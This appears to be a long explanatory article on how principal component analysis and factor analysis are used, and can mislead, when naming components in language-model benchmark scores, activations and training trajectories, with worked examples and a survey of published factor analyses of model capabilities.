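# When the first principal component means something in alignment research

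## What do principal component analysis and factor analysis compute?

Principal component analysis (PCA) and factor analysis are statistical methods for replacing many correlated measurements with a few derived ones. Karl Pearson and Harold Hotelling introduced PCA in papers published in 1901 and 1933. Factor analysis began in 1904, when the psychologist Charles Spearman tried to explain why schoolchildren's grades in different subjects rise and fall together. Both methods are now common in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems behave as people intend. A researcher typically starts with a large table of numbers, extracts the component that accounts for most of the variation, looks at what lies at either end of it, and gives it a name such as "general capability" or "truth". The methods return only numbers, so the researcher needs separate evidence that the name fits.

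The tables are mostly of three kinds:

| Data | Each row | Each column | Names for the largest component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots | A benchmark, meaning a standard set of test questions | "General capability", "alignment" |
| Activations | A text that one model processes | One coordinate of the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally | "Truth", "refusal", "the Assistant" |
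| Preference data | A pair of responses to the same prompt | A feature on which the two responses can differ, such as length | "Quality" |

### Finding the first component

PCA gives each column a weight. A row's score is the sum of its entries, each multiplied by its column's weight. PCA chooses the weights that spread the rows' scores as far apart as possible.

*Principal component analysis* (Jolliffe and Cadima, 2016) gives the standard derivation. Let C be the covariance matrix, a square table with each data column's variance on the diagonal and the covariance of each pair of columns elsewhere. For a vector of weights w, the variance of the scores is w′Cw, where w′ is w written as a row. The first principal component (PC1) is the unit vector w, meaning one whose squared weights add up to one, that makes w′Cw as large as possible. Without that restriction there would be no maximum, because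 doubling every weight quadruples the variance.

The solution satisfies Cw = λw, which means that multiplying w by the matrix C only rescales it. The vector w is called an eigenvector of C, and the scaling factor λ is its eigenvalue. Here the eigenvalue is also the variance of the scores, so PC1 is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. Each later component has the greatest variance among all weighted sums uncorrelated with the components before it. The eigenvalues add up to the total variance of the columns, and a component's explained variance is its eigenvalue divided by that total. "Explained" here means only that this share of the spread lies along one line. The number of components to keep is set by convention or by rules such as parallel analysis, which keeps only components whose eigenvalues are larger than those found in random data of the same shape.

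A loading measures how strongly a column is related to a component, but authors report it on two scales. Some report the weights in w. Others multiply those weights by the square root of the eigenvalue, which for standardised data gives the correlations between the columns and the component. The sign of a component is arbitrary on either scale, because −w solves the problem whenever w does. PCA on activations may find a line that separates true statements from false ones, but the researcher needs labelled examples to tell which end is true.

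Researchers can sometimes name principal components well. Jolliffe and Cadima analyse nine measurements on 88 fossil teeth from an early mammal. PC1 accounts for 78.8% of the variance and all its loadings share a sign, so they interpret it as overall size. The second component, with 16.7%, contrasts three length measurements with six of height and width, and they interpret it as an aspect of shape. These names are easy to check against the raw data. For example, the tooth they pick out at the large end of PC1 is the biggest of the 88 on six of the nine measurements. Researchers have no similar direct measurements of a language model's "alignment".

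### Centring and standardising

Centring the data, a routine step before the analysis, can change which component comes first. It means subtracting each column's average. Without it, the method maximises the average squared score, which includes the squared mean as well as the variance. If all the rows sit far from zero in roughly the same place, the first direction then points towards their average and describes what the rows have in common more than how they differ. Jolliffe and Cadima report that centred and uncentred analyses often share many eigenvectors, so skipping this step may have a limited effect. They also complain that some fields use the name "singular value decomposition" only for the uncentred version, although the same computation on centred data is ordinary PCA.

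Standardising means dividing each centred column by its standard deviation, so that every column has variance one. Suppose two benchmarks correlate at 0.5. The first is scored from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of 20, and the second from 0 to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.2. PCA on the raw scores puts nearly all the weight on the first benchmark, and PC1 explains 99.99% of the variance. After standardising, the two weights are equal and PC1 explains 75%, even though the models and their answers haven't changed. Standardising is the sensible choice for benchmarks on different scales. The choice is less obvious for activations, because their coordinates already share a scale and standardising magnifies those that barely vary.

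Another difficulty is that activation tables often have more columns than rows. With n rows, centred data have at most n − 1 components with nonzero variance. Jolliffe and Cadima cite work showing that when columns far outnumber rows, the sample components can, in some circumstances, bear little resemblance to the population components.

### Four benchmarks

Suppose many models take four benchmarks, the scores are standardised, and every pair of benchmarks correlates at 0.7. Because the correlations are all equal, PC1 weights the benchmarks equally. The squared weights must sum to one, so each weight is 0.5. The sixteen entries of the correlation matrix (four ones and twelve 0.7s) sum to 12.4, so w′Cw is 0.25 × 12.4 = 3.1, which equals 1 + 3(0.7). Total variance is 4, one unit per benchmark, so PC1 accounts for 77.5% of it. The other three eigenvalues are 0.3 each.

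With every correlation at 0.3, the weights stay equal, the first eigenvalue falls to 1 + 3(0.3) = 1.9, and PC1 explains 47.5% of the variance. Even with four uncorrelated benchmarks, PC1 would explain 25%, because the four components would share the variance equally. The percentage also depends on the number of benchmarks. With forty benchmarks that all correlate at 0.3, PC1 explains only about 32% of the variance, although the pairwise correlations are the same as with four.

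A model's score on this PC1 is half the sum of its standardised results, so ranking models by PC1 gives the same order as ranking them by their average standardised result. In this example, a researcher who calls PC1 "general capability" is applying that label to the average.

### The factor model

Factor analysis starts from a hypothesis about where the numbers come from. Write x for one model's standardised scores. The factor model is

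x = Lf + e

where f holds the model's values on a few unobserved factors, L holds the loadings, and e holds a separate error for each benchmark. In the textbook version the factors have variance one and are uncorrelated with each other, and the errors are uncorrelated with the factors and among themselves. It follows, as Shalizi (2016), in *Factor Models*, shows, that benchmarks correlate only through the factors they share. With a single factor, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings.

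Loadings of about 0.84, the square root of 0.7, on all four benchmarks reproduce the matrix of 0.7s, because the product of any two loadings is 0.7. A benchmark's squared loading is its communality, the share of its variance that the common factors account for. Here the communality is 0.7, and the remaining 0.3 is variance specific to the benchmark, from sources such as odd formatting, mislabelled answers, or a skill that no other test requires.

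PCA does not separate out that specific part. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) describes PCA as the factor model with the error term set to zero, so that all variance counts as common variance. In the example, PC1 has a variance of 3.1, of which 2.8 comes from the common factor and 0.3 from benchmark-specific noise. PC1 therefore accounts for 77.5% of the total variance, while the factor accounts for 70%. When the correlations are 0.3, the gap is wider, at 47.5% against 30%.

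It is less clear how much this matters on real scores. In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) ran both methods on the results of 60 language models on 44 benchmarks. The eight factors they kept explained most of the variance in every benchmark. MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, had the most specific variance left over, at 38%. They then compared both methods with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models. Across 13 models, the average of the factor scores had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the Arena ratings, while the average of the PCA scores had only 0.28. Maimon and colleagues take this as evidence for factor analysis, but the evidence is weak. The comparison covers only 13 models, an average over several components depends on the arbitrary sign of each one, and the plain average of the benchmark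 scores did better than either method, at about 0.86.

The stronger argument for the factor model is that data can contradict it. Four benchmarks have six correlations between them, and a one-factor model must match all six with only four loadings. Suppose two of the benchmarks test mathematics and two test trivia, with correlations of 0.9 within each pair and 0.6 across pairs. PC1 is the same as when every correlation was 0.7: equal weights, an eigenvalue of 3.1, and 77.5% of the variance. But no one-factor model can produce these correlations. Under one factor, the product of the two within-pair correlations must equal the product of any two cross-pair correlations that together involve all four benchmarks, and here the products are 0.81 and 0.36. Explained variance does not distinguish the two cases. Shalizi warns against using it to judge fit at all, citing simulations in which data that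 came from no factor model still gave values of 0.4 or 0.5, about what published factor analyses typically report.

### Rotation

Two factors do reproduce the mathematics and trivia example, and they do so in more than one way. One solution has a general factor with a loading of 0.87 on all four benchmarks, plus a contrast factor with loadings of 0.39 on the mathematics pair and −0.39 on the trivia pair. Turn the two axes by 45 degrees and the solution becomes a mathematics factor, with loadings of 0.89 on its own pair and 0.34 on the other, and a trivia factor with the reverse. Both versions imply the same correlations to the last decimal. One researcher could report a general ability and another could report two separate skills, and no amount of further data of this kind would show which of them was right. (Four benchmarks are really too few for fitting two factors, but adding more does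 not remove the ambiguity.)

According to Shalizi (2015), in *Factor Models in Statistics*, the data can determine the space that the factors span and the amount of noise around it, but not the choice of axes inside that space. Statisticians usually pick the rotation that makes the loadings simplest to read, for example by pushing them towards large or near-zero values. Karl Rohe and Muzhe Zeng have defended one popular rule for doing this, varimax, as a real method of inference. Shalizi replies in the same notebook that varimax is reasonable if the world has preferred axes, with most cases standing out on only one or a few of them. Anyone applying varimax to language models would have to argue for that assumption.

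PCA avoids this problem because its maximum-variance rule picks the axes. PC1 also stays the same however many further components a researcher keeps, which is not true of a first factor. When Shalizi fitted a factor model to eight statistics on the US states, the first factor's loading on illiteracy was −0.875 in the one-factor model and −0.466 in the four-factor model. PC1's stability follows from the definition of PCA, so it is not evidence that PC1 corresponds to anything.

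### What a name asserts

Researchers who name a component may be making any of three claims, which differ greatly in strength. The weakest is that the component summarises the data, meaning that the columns vary together and one weighted sum captures most of their variation. The percentage of variance explained is then arithmetic, and the only thing to dispute is whether the name describes the loadings fairly.

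A stronger claim is that the component predicts data that wasn't used to compute it, such as scores on a new benchmark. PCA doesn't make such predictions by itself, but a researcher can use component scores in a regression and test it on held-out data. Kearns discusses observational scaling laws, a method that uses the first three components of a set of benchmark scores to predict results on other tasks, more accurately than model size or training computation can. Such predictions can succeed whatever the components represent, and Kearns suspects that the first component is largely a proxy for model size.

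The strongest claim about a component is that it represents a cause, meaning that the model has some property and changing that property would change the scores. Shalizi grants that this is sometimes right, but a good fit cannot establish it, because rotated solutions fit equally well and imply different causes. Evidence has to come from an intervention or from other knowledge of the system. Researchers who work with activations have an advantage because they can intervene directly. A component of activations is a direction, a line in activation space along which a property is thought to vary. PCA is one way to find directions. Another is difference in means, which subtracts the average activation on one class of inputs from the average on another. Researchers can change a model's activations along a direction while it runs, which they call steering, and observe how its behaviour changes.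 If refusals increase, the direction has some causal influence on refusing, but it might also influence other behaviours, and "refusal" might be too narrow a name for it.

Naming a component or factor raises the question of construct validity, the degree to which a measure captures the property it is said to measure. The classic account, *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955), describes an imaginary test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. The test can be used to predict sweating without any claim about what it measures. If someone claims that it measures proneness to anxiety, however, it might instead measure academic ambition, since ambitious students may also sweat over exams. More evidence can decide between the two interpretations. In the example, scores also correlate with friends'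 ratings of tenseness (0.45) and with an established anxiety scale (0.68), but hardly at all with vocational aims or social class, which should be related to ambition.

When AI researchers name a component or factor after a property they hope to find, the most common alternative explanations are confounds, variables such as response length or model size that vary with the property and can be mistaken for it. Ruling them out takes both kinds of evidence in the anxiety example, which are correlations with the measures that should be related and a lack of correlation with those that should not. Kearns applies the same standard to benchmarks. If a mathematics benchmark correlates no more strongly with another mathematics benchmark than with a geography quiz, the scores give no reason to infer a separate mathematical ability, even if the models score well on mathematics.

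## Why can a large first component appear without a single cause?

When all the measures in a set correlate positively with each other, a pattern called the positive manifold, PC1 accounts for a large share of the variance and all its weights have the same sign. Researchers often read these two features as signs of a general factor, meaning a single factor on which every measure loads positively, but they add no evidence beyond the positive correlations.

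The signs follow from the Perron–Frobenius theorem. If every entry of a square matrix is positive, the entries of its leading eigenvector all share a sign. For a correlation matrix C, the first component's weights w maximize w′Cw among weights whose squares add up to one. Making any negative weights positive leaves that sum unchanged. Each pair of tests contributes the product of their weights and their correlation to w′Cw, so if all the correlations are positive, the change lowers no term and raises every term whose two weights had opposite signs. Weights with mixed signs therefore cannot give the maximum. No weight can be zero either, because Cw = λw and every entry of Cw is positive once the weights are nonnegative.

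The correlations also set a minimum for the size of PC1. Equal weights on K standardised tests give a variance of 1 + (K − 1)r̄, where r̄ is the average correlation, and PC1's variance must be at least that large. For ten tests with an average correlation of 0.5, PC1 therefore accounts for at least 5.5 of the 10 units of total variance, or 55%.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, ran PCA on the scores of 19 language models on five benchmarks and found first-component weights between 0.44 and 0.46 on all five. Krakauer describes these positive weights as confirming a general factor, but they had to share a sign because all ten correlations between the benchmarks were positive. *g versus c*, a comparison of individual and collective intelligence, notes that correlation matrices from human IQ tests often contain zero and negative entries. In those cases the weights aren't guaranteed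 to share a sign, so their signs are informative.

### Three worlds with the same correlations

Suppose researchers give ten tests to many language models, and every pair of tests correlates at 0.5. PC1 then weights the tests equally and explains 55% of the variance, while each of the other nine components explains 5%. At least three very different processes could have produced these numbers.

In a one-ability world, models differ in a single ability, which accounts for half the variance of each test. The rest is noise specific to that test. Each test loads about 0.71 on the ability, so any two tests correlate at 0.5. People who call PC1 "general capability" usually mean something like this.

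The psychologist Godfrey Thomson proposed a different process in 1916, as an alternative to Spearman's theory of intelligence. In Thomson's sampling model, the mind contains a great many small, independent elements, and each test draws on some of them. According to *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable*, every element, or "bond", had the same chance of being drawn. Say there are N elements, each with variance one, and a test's score is the sum of the elements it uses. If test i uses a random fraction p_i of them, its variance is p_i N. Tests i and j share about p_i p_j N elements, which is also their covariance. Dividing by the two standard deviations gives

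r = p_i p_j N / √(p_i N × p_j N) = √(p_i p_j)

When every test draws on half the elements, all the correlations are 0.5, even though only about one element in a thousand contributes to all ten tests. The sampling model fits the one-factor model whatever fraction p_i of the elements each test draws on, because the correlation √(p_i p_j) is the product of the two tests' loadings, √p_i and √p_j. The factor is the sum of all N elements. This sum is a real quantity, and a model's PC1 score estimates it reasonably well, but it combines many unrelated things.

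In a two-generation world, half the models are old and half are new. Within each generation the ten abilities are independent with variance one, so a model that beats its contemporaries on one test is no more likely to beat them on another. The new models, however, score d standard deviations higher on average on every test. Pooling the generations adds d²/4 to the variance of each test and the same amount to each covariance, which gives

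r = (d²/4) / (1 + d²/4)

With d = 2 the correlation is again 0.5.

PCA cannot tell these worlds apart, because it uses only the correlation matrix, which is the same in all three. Factor analysis cannot either, since a one-factor model with loadings of 0.71 reproduces every correlation exactly. The two-generation world is the easiest to detect by other means. Its correlations vanish when the researcher analyses each generation separately, and a histogram of the average scores shows two clumps more than six within-generation standard deviations apart. There would be no clumps if releases were spread evenly over several years, and release date is a serious concern with real benchmark scores. Distinguishing one ability from many elements is harder and probably requires an intervention. Raising the single ability would improve all ten scores, while raising one of Thomson's elements would very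 slightly improve about five of them.

### The dispute over human intelligence

Psychologists have argued about the same ambiguity for more than a century. Spearman attributed the positive correlations between test scores to one general factor, g, which he thought of as a kind of mental energy. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* estimates that g typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in intelligence tests. In the 1930s Louis Thurstone extended the model to several factors and rotated the axes so that each lay close to a cluster of similar tests. Separate abilities, such as verbal comprehension and spatial reasoning, replaced the general factor. Rotation does not change how well the model fits, so the correlations could not show which description was right.

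As a partial compromise, psychologists now commonly place g at the top of a hierarchy, above the factors for separate groups of tests, because those factors still correlate with each other, as *Do Executive Attentional Processes Uniquely or Commonly Explain Psychometric g* describes. But the positive correlations between the group factors need an explanation just as much as the correlations between individual tests did.

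The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould made the best-known attack on g in *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981), accusing its defenders of reification, the mistake of treating a mathematical abstraction as a thing in the head. He relied on Thurstone's rotations, which make g disappear. He also pointed out that a table of unrelated quantities that all rise over the years, such as a person's age, the population of Mexico and the price of Swiss cheese, would have a strong first component with no useful meaning. The charge of reification is fair against anyone who infers a cause from the component alone, but it doesn't show that no such cause exists.

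van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, set out what is at stake with two comparisons. If someone takes readings from several mediocre thermometers in different places, the common factor in the readings is temperature, which really does cause them. An economic index also summarises many correlated figures, but the index doesn't cause any of them. They argue that anyone who treats g like temperature owes an account of what it is and how it acts, and that a century of research has produced no agreed one.

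Their own model, mutualism, has no common cause. It uses equations from ecology for species that help each other grow. Each ability grows towards its own limit, and progress in one ability raises the level that others can reach. For example, a larger vocabulary helps a child reason, and better reasoning helps the child learn words. The limits are uncorrelated across abilities, but the abilities become correlated during development. When all the interactions are equally strong, the abilities have exactly the covariance matrix of a one-factor model with equal loadings.

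The interactions can be weak. At equilibrium, each ability equals its own limit plus a contribution from every other ability. If there are ten abilities and their limits are independent with equal variance, the abilities correlate at 0.5 when each adds about 7.5% of its level to each of the others. Mutualism is therefore a fourth way to produce the table in the example.

Both alternatives have been challenged. Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck objected that some very narrow tests load highly on g, whereas the sampling model implies that a narrow test should draw on few elements. They also noted that brain damage sometimes causes very specific impairments, and that scores for repeating digits forwards and backwards often correlate only modestly, although the tasks are plainly related. Van der Maas and colleagues doubt that all these findings are robust. Gilles Gignac challenged mutualism by arguing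 that g is stable from about age three, when the model implies that the correlations should still be developing. Van der Maas and Kan have published a rebuttal.

Defenders of g have two strong replies. One is that g predicts academic achievement, job performance, income, and even health and longevity. The other is that g hardly depends on the choice of tests. Krakauer cites work in which g factors from separately constructed test batteries correlated above 0.95. This is good evidence against g being an accident of which tests psychologists happened to write.

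But these replies support g as a measurement much more than as a cause. A sum of many independent elements would also predict success in jobs that draw on many of those elements. All three worlds also imply that different batteries will agree. If two batteries had ten tests each and all twenty tests correlated at 0.5, the average scores on the two batteries would correlate at 0.91 and the underlying factors would correlate perfectly. This would be true even if the only thing the tests had in common was that newer models do better on them.

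### Arches, waves and random walks

Gould's list of rising quantities is an example of ordered data, in which neighbouring rows resemble each other. Alignment researchers produce such data when they record a model's activations over successive turns of a conversation, or collect its weights or outputs at successive checkpoints (copies saved during training). PCA ignores the order of the rows, but data that follow a smooth path have a characteristic set of components, whatever the data measure.

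The extreme case is a random walk, in which each step is random and independent of the earlier ones. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, proved that for a long walk in a space with many more dimensions than steps, component k explains 6/(π²k²) of the variance. PC1 therefore explains 61% and PC2 15%. PC1 of a thousand independent random points in 10,000 dimensions would explain only about 0.2%. PC1 is larger for a walk because each position is the sum of all the steps so far, so positions close in time are close in space and the two ends are far apart.

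The scores also follow a regular pattern. During the walk, the PC1 score follows half a cosine wave, moving smoothly from one extreme to the other, while the PC2 score follows a full wave and turns back halfway. Plotting one against the other gives an arch. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched these predictions closely. A researcher who saw the same arch in data from a training run might call PC1 "progress" and PC2 "a transition midway through training", but neither name would describe anything the model had learned.

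Arches also appear when the order is meaningful. Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008), in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, analysed 669 votes by 401 members of the US House of Representatives in 2005. They used multidimensional scaling, a relative of PCA that works from the distances between rows, and report that PCA on the votes gave a similar picture. The first dimension separated the parties, and each party formed a horseshoe in the next two. They explain this with a model in which the members of a party stand at equal intervals along a line and only the distances between near neighbours are informative. The first component of such data rises along the line and the second changes direction in the middle, so a single ordering takes up two dimensions.

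The recovered ordering broadly agreed with two published ratings of how liberal each member was, but it was not simply a measure of ideology. Mary Bono and Gil Gutknecht, both Republicans, each took the liberal position on 3 of the 20 votes used in one rating, but never on the same vote, so they ranked 248th and 373rd in the ordering.

Similar patterns have misled researchers in other fields. In many species, populations that live near each other are genetically similar. Frichot, Schoville and colleagues explain in *Correcting Principal Component Maps for Effects of Spatial Autocorrelation* (2012) that this similarity alone produces periodic shapes on maps of the components, which researchers can mistake for traces of particular migrations. In neuroscience, Maxwell Shinn showed in 2023 that PCA produces "phantom oscillations" from signals that are smooth or shifted in time. Commenting on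 Shinn's paper in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (2023), Dyer and Kording point out that very different datasets can share these components, which makes it hard to give them a specific meaning.

Small timing differences can create an extra component. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* gives the example of many neurons that carry one bell-shaped signal z(t), each with its own strength a_i. If they fire simultaneously, the data lie along one direction. If neuron i is shifted by a small time τ_i, its response is approximately a_i z(t) + a_i τ_i z′(t), where z′ is the signal's rate of change. PCA then finds a second component that resembles z′, although there is only one signal.

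A dominant PC1 and a smooth curve across training checkpoints are therefore not evidence of a developmental stage. Real training isn't a pure random walk. When Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein tracked the weights of ResNet-50-v2, an image classifier with about 25 million parameters, the variances of the principal components resembled those of a random walk with strong drift (a consistent push in one direction). In a long walk with drift, PC1 is the direction of the drift. That direction may well matter, but PCA finds it because the model kept moving that way, whatever the reason.

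How finely a researcher divides the path also affects the result. *Progressive Cramming* (2026) describes a method for compressing a text into a single learned input vector from which a language model can reproduce it. The method adds the text's tokens (word pieces) in stages. The paper reports that with one token per stage, about 33 components were needed to cover 99% of the variance along the path. With 128 tokens per stage, about 2.4 were needed, although the vector ended up storing almost the same amount of text. Those runs completed only two or three stages, which leaves little room for more components.

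A principal component of data collected during training is more credible when evidence from outside the PCA agrees with it. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues trained small transformers on regression problems built from varying numbers of tasks, then ran PCA on the outputs of all the models at all checkpoints (*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, 2025). The first two components explained only 27.5% of the variance, but PC2 was correlated with the difference between a general solution and one specialised to the training tasks. With intermediate numbers of tasks, the models' paths bent towards the general solution before turning to the specialised one.

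An arch could look much the same, and Carroll and colleagues caution that PCA of time series needs careful interpretation. But their reading has independent support. They calculated both solutions mathematically and added them to the plot only after running the PCA. The models' error on unfamiliar tasks also fell and then rose again, as expected if they first learned the general solution and later lost it.

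A model's activations at turn 20 of a conversation depend on a context that includes the previous 19 turns, so neighbouring turns are likely to have similar activations, and PC1 may mostly track the conversation's length or changing subject. Before naming PC1 after a change in the model's character, a researcher could remove what turn number predicts and check whether PC1 still tracks that change in what remains. They could also check whether the same direction appears in conversations on unrelated subjects, and whether PC1 is larger than in random walks of the same length.

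### What parallel analysis rules out

Even unrelated columns have some correlation by chance, and PCA always finds a largest component in them. Parallel analysis estimates how large that component would be. The procedure is as follows:

1. Standardise the columns of the real table and compute its eigenvalues.
2. Create a random table with the same number of rows and columns. *Beyond Unidimensionality* (2026), which applies the method to performance ratings, draws normally distributed random numbers. Krakauer shuffles each column of the real table separately, which destroys the correlations but keeps each column's own distribution.
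3. Compute the eigenvalues of the random table, and repeat many times (500 in *Beyond Unidimensionality*, 10,000 in Krakauer's analysis).
4. Find the 95th percentile of the random first eigenvalues, then of the second ones, and so on. Keep the real components, starting with the first, for as long as each exceeds its own threshold.

In Krakauer's table of 19 models and five benchmarks, the threshold for PC1 was 2.06, and its actual eigenvalue of 4.50 easily passed. If the five benchmarks were unrelated, PC1 would explain about 20% of the variance in a very large table, but with only 19 rows chance can raise that to 41%. With seven models the threshold rose to 2.89, or 58% of the variance. A PC1 of 55%, as in the example of the three worlds, would fall below that threshold even if it came from one real ability.

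Passing the test rules out only independent noise. With ten tests and a hundred models, the threshold would be below 2, and the eigenvalue of 5.5 would exceed it in all three worlds (one-ability, sampling and two-generation). A random walk also passes, because the test compares it with random tables whose rows are independent, and a walk's rows are not. *Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA* (2017) proves that, under certain conditions, parallel analysis on large tables selects the factors that stand out clearly from the noise. But the theorem concerns the size of a factor's effect and does not distinguish between possible causes.

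Parallel analysis can also miss real factors that come after a large one. In Krakauer's table, PC1 took 4.50 of the total variance of 5, which left about 0.5 for the other four components to share. The threshold for the second component was 1.48, so it could not have passed. More rows don't always solve this. In the earlier example of two mathematics and two trivia benchmarks, the second eigenvalue is 0.7. In random data with very many rows, every eigenvalue is close to one, so parallel analysis would keep only PC1, although a one-factor model does not fit. Retaining only one component is therefore weak evidence that there is only one factor.

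### Would other rows give the same component?

A researcher can use the bootstrap to test whether PC1 depends on a few unusual rows. This means drawing rows from the table at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original, then running PCA again. After many repetitions, the angles between the new first components and the original one show how stable the direction is. A simpler check is to rerun PCA with one row left out at a time. When Krakauer did this with 22 models and four benchmarks, PC1 never turned by more than 0.2 degrees. With 19 models and five benchmarks, it turned by 1.9 degrees on average, and by 5.6 degrees when DeepSeek V3 was left out.

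These angles are small, but PC1 is easily stable when all the correlations are high and similar, because its weights then have to stay nearly equal. It is least stable when the two largest eigenvalues are nearly equal. Changing a few rows can then swap the first two components or rotate each a long way towards the other's original direction, so a name given to the first component in one sample may not fit the first component in the next.

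Resampling cannot correct for how the researcher chose the rows. In the two-generation world, every bootstrap sample contains roughly the same mixture of old and new models as the original table, so PC1 looks stable. But if only 10% of the models had been new, the correlations would have been 0.26 and PC1 would have explained 34% of the variance. With a single generation, it would have explained 10%, the minimum for ten tests. This is a practical worry in population genetics, where researchers choose which groups to include and how many people to take from each. *PCA Raises Red Flags* describes work by Eran Elhaik of Lund University, who used synthetic and real datasets to argue that PCA results in that field can be inconsistent and unreliable.

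The percentage of variance PC1 explains depends on the sample even when there is a real common cause. If a researcher in the one-ability world studied only the better models, and the variance in their ability was half that of the full population, the correlations would fall from 0.5 to 0.33 and PC1 from 55% to 40%. Many language models are also modified versions of the same base model, so their rows are related. Treating twenty such versions as twenty independent rows makes PC1 look more certain than it is. Resampling whole families of models together would be safer.

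## Do benchmark scores reduce to one general capability?

Researchers have applied PCA and factor analysis to language models' benchmark scores since at least 2023. They agree that a model that does well on one test usually does well on others, but they report anywhere from one to eight factors. Much of the disagreement comes from how they count factors and which tests they include.

### From three factors to eight, and to one

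In an early analysis, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) used the scores of 29 GPT-3-era models on 27 tasks. Correlations between tasks averaged 0.56. They chose the number of factors with the Hull method, which weighs goodness of fit against simplicity, and got three. They named the factors comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next word of a text). Together the three explain 82% of the variance.

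The best evidence that these factors differ comes from instruction tuning, further training that teaches a model to follow requests. Instruction-tuned models scored higher on reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) and lower on language modelling (−0.50), which would be surprising if both factors reflected one ability. However, Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that the three-factor model fitted poorly. The reasoning factor also depends heavily on the two largest InstructGPT models, predecessors of ChatGPT, which account for about 78% of the variance in the published reasoning scores. The factor may therefore partly reflect whatever OpenAI did differently with those two models.

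The three factors correlate with each other at 0.22 to 0.51, so there could still be a general factor above them. A general factor with loadings of about 1.00 on comprehension, 0.51 on reasoning and 0.43 on language modelling would reproduce those correlations exactly. But three loadings can usually reproduce three correlations, so this fit isn't evidence for a general factor.

Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, looked directly for a general factor. They began with 3,862 models from Hugging Face and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. Scores on their 12 tests were all positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for typical human ability tests.

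The researchers had predicted four abilities beneath a general one, but that model gave negative variances, which are impossible. Parallel analysis suggested one factor, but a one-factor model also fitted badly. They settled on a general factor plus a smaller one for knowledge and reading, and let three pairs of tests share additional variance. This model fitted well, and its general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance. But they had adjusted the model to the same data, so the good fit doesn't independently confirm it.

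The tests were also rather similar. Nine of the 12 came from MMLU, and the three sets of knowledge questions correlated at 0.98 or 0.99. Ilić and Gignac accept that this narrow selection may have inflated the general factor. They also say it is unclear whether the factor reflects intelligence or "achievement", meaning expertise acquired in training. Krakauer later cited their study as favouring achievement, a stronger conclusion than they drew.

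Other researchers wanted components mainly for prediction. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, ran PCA on 77 base models (models without instruction tuning) and eight benchmarks. PC1 explained nearly 80% of the variance and the first three components about 97%. They called the three general, reasoning and programming capability. To predict performance on a harder task, they fitted the equation

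σ⁻¹(E) ≈ β′S + α

where E is a model's error rate on the task, S holds its three component scores, and σ⁻¹ is the inverse of the S-shaped logistic curve. The weights β and the constant α come from weaker models, and the fitted equation then predicts the results of stronger ones.

With this method, Ruan and colleagues predicted GPT-4's performance on multi-step agent tasks using only models weaker than GPT-3.5. They also predicted abilities that had seemed to emerge suddenly in large models, using data from models smaller than Llama 2 7B. These results show that a few standard benchmarks carry a lot of information about other tasks. They don't support the names given to the components, because the regression would make the same predictions from any rotation of the three scores.

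Maimon and colleagues reported the most factors, with eight. These were fairly stable, rotating by less than 14 degrees when they left out a random 30% of the models. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 helped to name the factors from summaries of the benchmarks with the highest loadings, but the loadings give some of the names little support. The factor that sounds most relevant to alignment, "social and ethical judgment", has its largest positive loading, only 0.38, on a test of recognising toxic comments, and so accounts for about 14% of the variance in that test's scores. Its only other sizeable positive loading is on MMLU.

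Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, again found a single factor when they analysed 156 models on 10 widely used benchmarks. It explained 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76. They take this partly as a criticism of the benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing.

Their own tests, adapted from neuropsychology, suggest that a standard selection of benchmarks can miss some abilities. Across ten models, the average score on these tests correlated at 0.86 with the average on standard benchmarks. But the correlation was only 0.09 for one part, visual puzzles in which the model completes a pattern of shapes. Ten models are too few to be conclusive, but *CogBattery* (2026) provides similar evidence. It tested models on cognitive tasks for which human results exist. Among the 54 models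 with complete scores, PC1 explained 39% of the variance and parallel analysis kept two dimensions.

### Why the counts disagree

| Study | Data | Rule for the number of factors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 models, 27 tasks | Hull method | Three correlated factors, 82% together |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models, 12 tests | Parallel analysis, then model fit | General factor with 65.6%, plus a smaller factor |
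| Ruan and colleagues | 77 models, 8 benchmarks | Cumulative variance | PC1 nearly 80%, three components about 97% |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 models, 44 benchmarks | Eigenvalue above one, and 85% of variance | Eight factors |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | Parallel analysis | One factor, 75% |
| *CogBattery* | 54 models, cognitive tasks | Parallel analysis | Two dimensions, PC1 39% |

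The rule for deciding how many factors to keep can by itself change the result. In one of Krakauer's analyses, with nine models and six benchmarks, the second eigenvalue was 1.49. The common rule of keeping every factor with an eigenvalue above one would give two factors. Parallel analysis gives one, because chance alone could produce a second eigenvalue of up to 1.92.

The eigenvalue-above-one rule is particularly lenient for a table with 60 rows and 44 columns. Even if the scores were unrelated, more than a dozen eigenvalues would exceed one, and the largest would be a little above three. Some of the eight factors might therefore fail a parallel analysis. Parallel analysis can also miss factors. It found only one in Ilić and Gignac's data, but the poor fit of their one-factor model suggests there was also a smaller one.

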